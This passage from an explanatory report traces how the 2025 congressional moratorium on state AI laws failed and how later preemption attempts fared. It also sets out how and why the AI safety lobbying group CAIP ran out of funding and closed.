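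Alvarez's explanation, bad drafting and the limits of reconciliation, is correct but incomplete. The Byrd rule pushed Cruz toward BEAD, which alarmed states counting on broadband money. But the awkward drafting would have mattered much less if Cruz had had a secure majority. Republican opposition in the states had already deprived him of one, so he needed Blackburn, and he lost her over a clause he had added to a deal meant to win her vote. The moratorium also put the bill at risk in the House, which had passed the first version by a single vote. Rep. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, had said she would vote against the final bill if it came back with the moratorium in it.

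AP, Transformer and Alvarez do not credit CAIP with any part in the moratorium's defeat. Transformer's writer knew of the group, since the 6 June issue that covered Cruz's first text also reported that CAIP had shut down for lack of funding.

### Later attempts

Supporters of preemption kept pursuing it after the vote. Guthrie said within days that he would look for another way to pass it, and Cruz included it in a legislative framework that September. In November 2025 House Republican leaders considered adding preemption to the annual defense bill, and Trump publicly attacked state overregulation of AI. Passing preemption through the defense bill would have required 60 votes in the Senate, and Congress left it out.

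In December 2025, Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to restrict some BEAD funding for states whose AI laws it considered onerous. The order again tied broadband money to state AI law, but a president cannot preempt state law by executive order alone.

The draft Great American AI Act of June 2026 proposed a three-year preemption, compared with ten years in the House version and five in the Cruz–Blackburn deal. Congress does not appear to have enacted it, or any other general ban on state AI laws, by early December 2026.

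## CAIP's closing and how it fits the timeline

Green-Lowe made CAIP's money problems public on 7 May 2025, four days before Guthrie released the moratorium's text. In *Please Donate to CAIP (Post 1 of 7 on AI Governance)*, an appeal he posted to online forums that AI safety donors read, he wrote that CAIP would have to close unless it found new funding within 30 days.

CAIP had ten staff and needed at least $1.6 million a year to keep them, or about $133,000 a month. More than 90 percent of that went to salaries and health insurance. CAIP had about $150,000 in cash, enough to last until the end of May, and no guaranteed income.

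CAIP gave more figures in *Support CAIP’s 3-month project on reducing chem-bio AI risk*, its page on the donation platform Manifund. Over the previous twelve months it had raised $288,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), a grant program backed by Jaan Tallinn, an early Skype engineer. Another $250,000 came from one private donor and $7,000 from small gifts. The total of $545,000 was less than a third of the $1.8 million annual budget listed on the same page.

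The Manifund project was an attempt to close the gap. CAIP asked for up to $400,000 to spend three months warning Congress about AI and chemical or biological weapons. Manifund's *Biosecurity* page at one point showed $100 raised, though more may have come in later. CAIP told donors that Congress would soon finish its budget negotiations and return to substantive work on AI. Within days, House Republicans put the moratorium into the budget bill.

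Green-Lowe listed five possible sources of money for the rest of 2025, but most of it would have come too late. The Future of Life Institute would not announce its grants until June, and SFF would probably not pay until September or October. The Siegel Foundation had not yet agreed to accept an application. A private donor had pledged money to a sister charity that the tax authorities had not yet approved. The fifth source was the Manifund project. He wrote that even if all five paid generously, CAIP would barely cover its costs for the year.

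Readers of the appeal reported gifts of $10,000 and $30,000, together enough to run CAIP for about nine days. Another reader wanted an agreement that nobody would pay unless the total reached a useful amount. Green-Lowe suggested Manifund, where pledges to the project would lapse if they totaled less than $50,000. But $50,000 would have kept CAIP running for only eleven days, so donors could still have given money to an organization that then closed.

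### What the money had paid for

CAIP started in June 2023 with four volunteers, none of whom had worked in politics. It made its first professional hires that winter, and much of the original group left soon afterward. It reached ten staff only in January 2025. CAIP averaged about six full-time workers over its life, according to Green-Lowe. In 2025, its two lobbyists covered all 535 members of Congress and about 250 committees and subcommittees.

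CAIP's 406 congressional meetings averaged roughly four a week. Most lasted half an hour, and CAIP tried to see the staff responsible for AI in most offices about once a quarter. Green-Lowe conceded that even an unwelcome group can usually get a meeting or two with a junior aide. He put more weight on repeat meetings with senior staff, such as legislative directors and committee lawyers, who also came to CAIP for advice.

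CAIP also held 20 events. At one in February 2025, teams from 14 universities showed congressional staff what current AI tools could do, including designing viruses and faking audio. Rep. Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, tried the exhibits. CAIP supplied questions for two House committee hearings, and members asked some of them.

These are CAIP's own figures, and they mostly measure activity. None of the three bills that CAIP helped edit became law, which Green-Lowe blamed on an unusually unproductive Congress. He also defended CAIP more broadly by saying it was preparing Congress for a crisis. A donor would find that hard to check, because good and bad preparation look much the same until the crisis comes.

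### The closing notice and afterward

Kraus announced the closing in *AI Policy Weekly #77*, probably on 29 or 30 May. He cited the quarterly results that Nvidia reported on 28 May and said CAIP was in its "last normal week".

CAIP closed for lack of funding, according to the notice. Kraus wrote that it was "essentially closed for the foreseeable future", though new donations might still revive it and it might support some small projects. In CAIP's final week, a colleague finished an estimate of what its model bill would cost the government and companies.

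According to the Center for AI Policy's donation page, it stopped most active operations "as of June 2025". It continued the confidential reviews of federal bills and the Policy Advocacy Network, a group of college AI safety teams it had launched in March. To restart fully, it wanted about $150,000 a month for at least six months, or $900,000.

In August 2026, the homepage of the Center for AI Policy (CAIP) still listed both activities. Green-Lowe offered free, confidential advice on draft bills with help from volunteer experts, and the student network was training people. CAIP had kept its legal status, and according to the homepage, many key team members would gladly return if it found funding. Neither the homepage nor the donation page mentions the moratorium.

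### CAIP and the moratorium, date by date

| Date (2025) | CAIP | The moratorium |
|---|---|---|
| 7 May | Green-Lowe appeals for money | |
| 11 May | | Guthrie releases the text |
| 14 May | | House committee approves it |
| 20 May | Panel on AI agents in a House office building | |
| 22 May | Report on AI agents | House passes the budget bill |
| About 29–30 May | Closing notice | |
| 5 June | Most operations have stopped | Cruz releases the broadband version |
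| 19 June | Report on whistleblowers | |
| 21 June | | Senate parliamentarian clears the broadband version |
| 29 June | | Blackburn and Cruz announce their deal |
| 1 July | Bill reviews and student network continue | Senate removes the moratorium, 99–1 |

CAIP's funding crisis began before the moratorium's text was public. By 7 May, CAIP had asked at least eight funders for money without success. Its earlier Manifund appeal for its 2025 advocacy was $20,000 short of its minimum around January, with 11 days left. The moratorium is not among the published reasons for CAIP's closing.

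CAIP kept its full team for less than three weeks after the moratorium proposal became public, and some staff were already looking for other jobs with Green-Lowe's encouragement. The House committee and floor votes both took place in those weeks. On 1 July, CAIP still had a director, a small reserve and a student network, but no regular lobbying operation.

A commenter on the appeal, who worked in government relations and knew Green-Lowe, thought the federal government would very likely try to override state AI laws within the next year. The commenter called it a critical time to lose an experienced team in Washington.

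### Why the money ran out

Green-Lowe wrote that several donors sent six-figure checks in 2024 after half an hour on Zoom. He spent about 80 hours recruiting an employee and about one hour raising the money for that person's annual salary. He chose the size of the team on that basis, but funding fell by more than half in 2025.

He blamed a sudden loss of reputation among AI safety funders. The funders that turned CAIP down included Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker that supports much AI safety work, as well as Longview Philanthropy and the Long-Term Future Fund. None gave him a specific criticism. Some said they had better opportunities or no longer thought politics was an effective way to make AI safer, and some had heard from third parties that CAIP was not worth funding. He also named Manifund as one of them, but a Manifund representative replied under the appeal that they had never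 spoken with CAIP.

In later comments, Green-Lowe put much of the blame on how funders reacted when his co-founder, Thomas Larsen, left in the spring of 2024, less than a year after CAIP began. According to Green-Lowe, Larsen had found political change harder than he expected and doubted that CAIP could become powerful enough in the short time he thought remained before superintelligent AI. Green-Lowe agreed that CAIP would probably fail but thought even a small chance of success was worth paying for. He accused funders of reading too much into one person's departure.

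Larsen's departure doesn't explain the timing of the crisis very well. He left about a year before it, and CAIP was still hiring in late 2024. His departure could have hurt CAIP later, when donors considered renewing their grants, but a funder would probably have needed other reasons to decline.

A former CAIP staff member, writing in September 2025, gave more weight to CAIP's own mistakes. People familiar with AI safety funding had told them that CAIP's problems were mostly its own, and that its biggest mistake was probably hiring too fast. Some employees did not suit their jobs, and the team lacked skills including technical expertise. A restructuring solved only some of these problems. The staff also disagreed about how to pursue CAIP's mission, which the former employee thought contributed to two founding members leaving early.

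Green-Lowe's figures fit the claim about hiring. CAIP reached its largest size in the month its bad year began. He said he could not cut staff without crippling the work, because congressional offices had asked pointed questions when CAIP lacked people in certain roles. But CAIP had five or fewer full-time employees for most of its first year, so it could have operated with a smaller staff, though less effectively.

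The former employee also argued that funders set too high a bar for advocacy. One worry was that a weak group would use up the limited patience congressional staff had for better groups. Another was that a clumsy group could make AI safety a partisan issue or help pass a bad law that Congress would never repeal. The former employee replied that meeting one group can make an official more interested in the next, and that AI was becoming a political issue anyway. The moratorium supports the last point, because House Republicans put AI regulation into a party-line budget bill without prompting from AI safety lobbyists.

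The broadest explanation for CAIP's closing is that AI safety funders favor research. In *An Activist View of AI Governance*, Green-Lowe estimated that the field had three governance researchers for every advocate. His former colleague thought five was more realistic. The colleague also estimated that less than 3 percent of AI safety funding went to direct advocacy, or about $20 million out of perhaps $800 million a year. That rough estimate drew on published grants and conversations, and the colleague gave a range of 1 to 15 percent. On this view, grantmakers tend to have research backgrounds and so find research easier to judge.

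Even if the estimate is right, $20 million would have covered CAIP's minimum budget twelve times over. Some funders were also paying for advocacy by other groups. Open Philanthropy had recommended a large grant to Americans for Responsible Innovation, and both SFF and the Future of Life Institute had funded Encode. Americans for Responsible Innovation and Encode later helped defeat the moratorium. A general bias toward research may explain why CAIP had few potential funders, but it doesn't explain why funders chose other advocates.

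CAIP's legal form further limited its funding options. As a 501(c)(4) nonprofit, it could lobby without the usual limits on charities, but its donors got no tax deduction. Many foundations and charitable accounts cannot easily give to such groups. CAIP also refused money from companies that build AI. Still, other AI advocacy groups with the same tax status found backers.

None of the funders that refused CAIP appears to have published its reasons. One commenter on the appeal argued that outsiders should take the refusals seriously anyway, because funders often know things they cannot say publicly and critics often want to stay anonymous. Green-Lowe answered that he would probably have accepted the judgment if someone had told him whom CAIP had offended or which of its proposals were unrealistic.

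He also complained that funders judged grants too informally. Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), who helped recommend grants for SFF, gives some support for this in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*. Mowshowitz wrote that he could not seriously investigate every promising application, even after spending far more than the required hours, and had to rely heavily on rules of thumb. But SFF was one of CAIP's funders, so this is weak evidence about why the others refused.

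CAIP probably closed because it expanded in 2024, when money was easy to raise, and its staffing problems and early departures then gave funders reasons to prefer other groups. So few funders paid for this kind of lobbying that losing the confidence of several at once would have been enough to close it.
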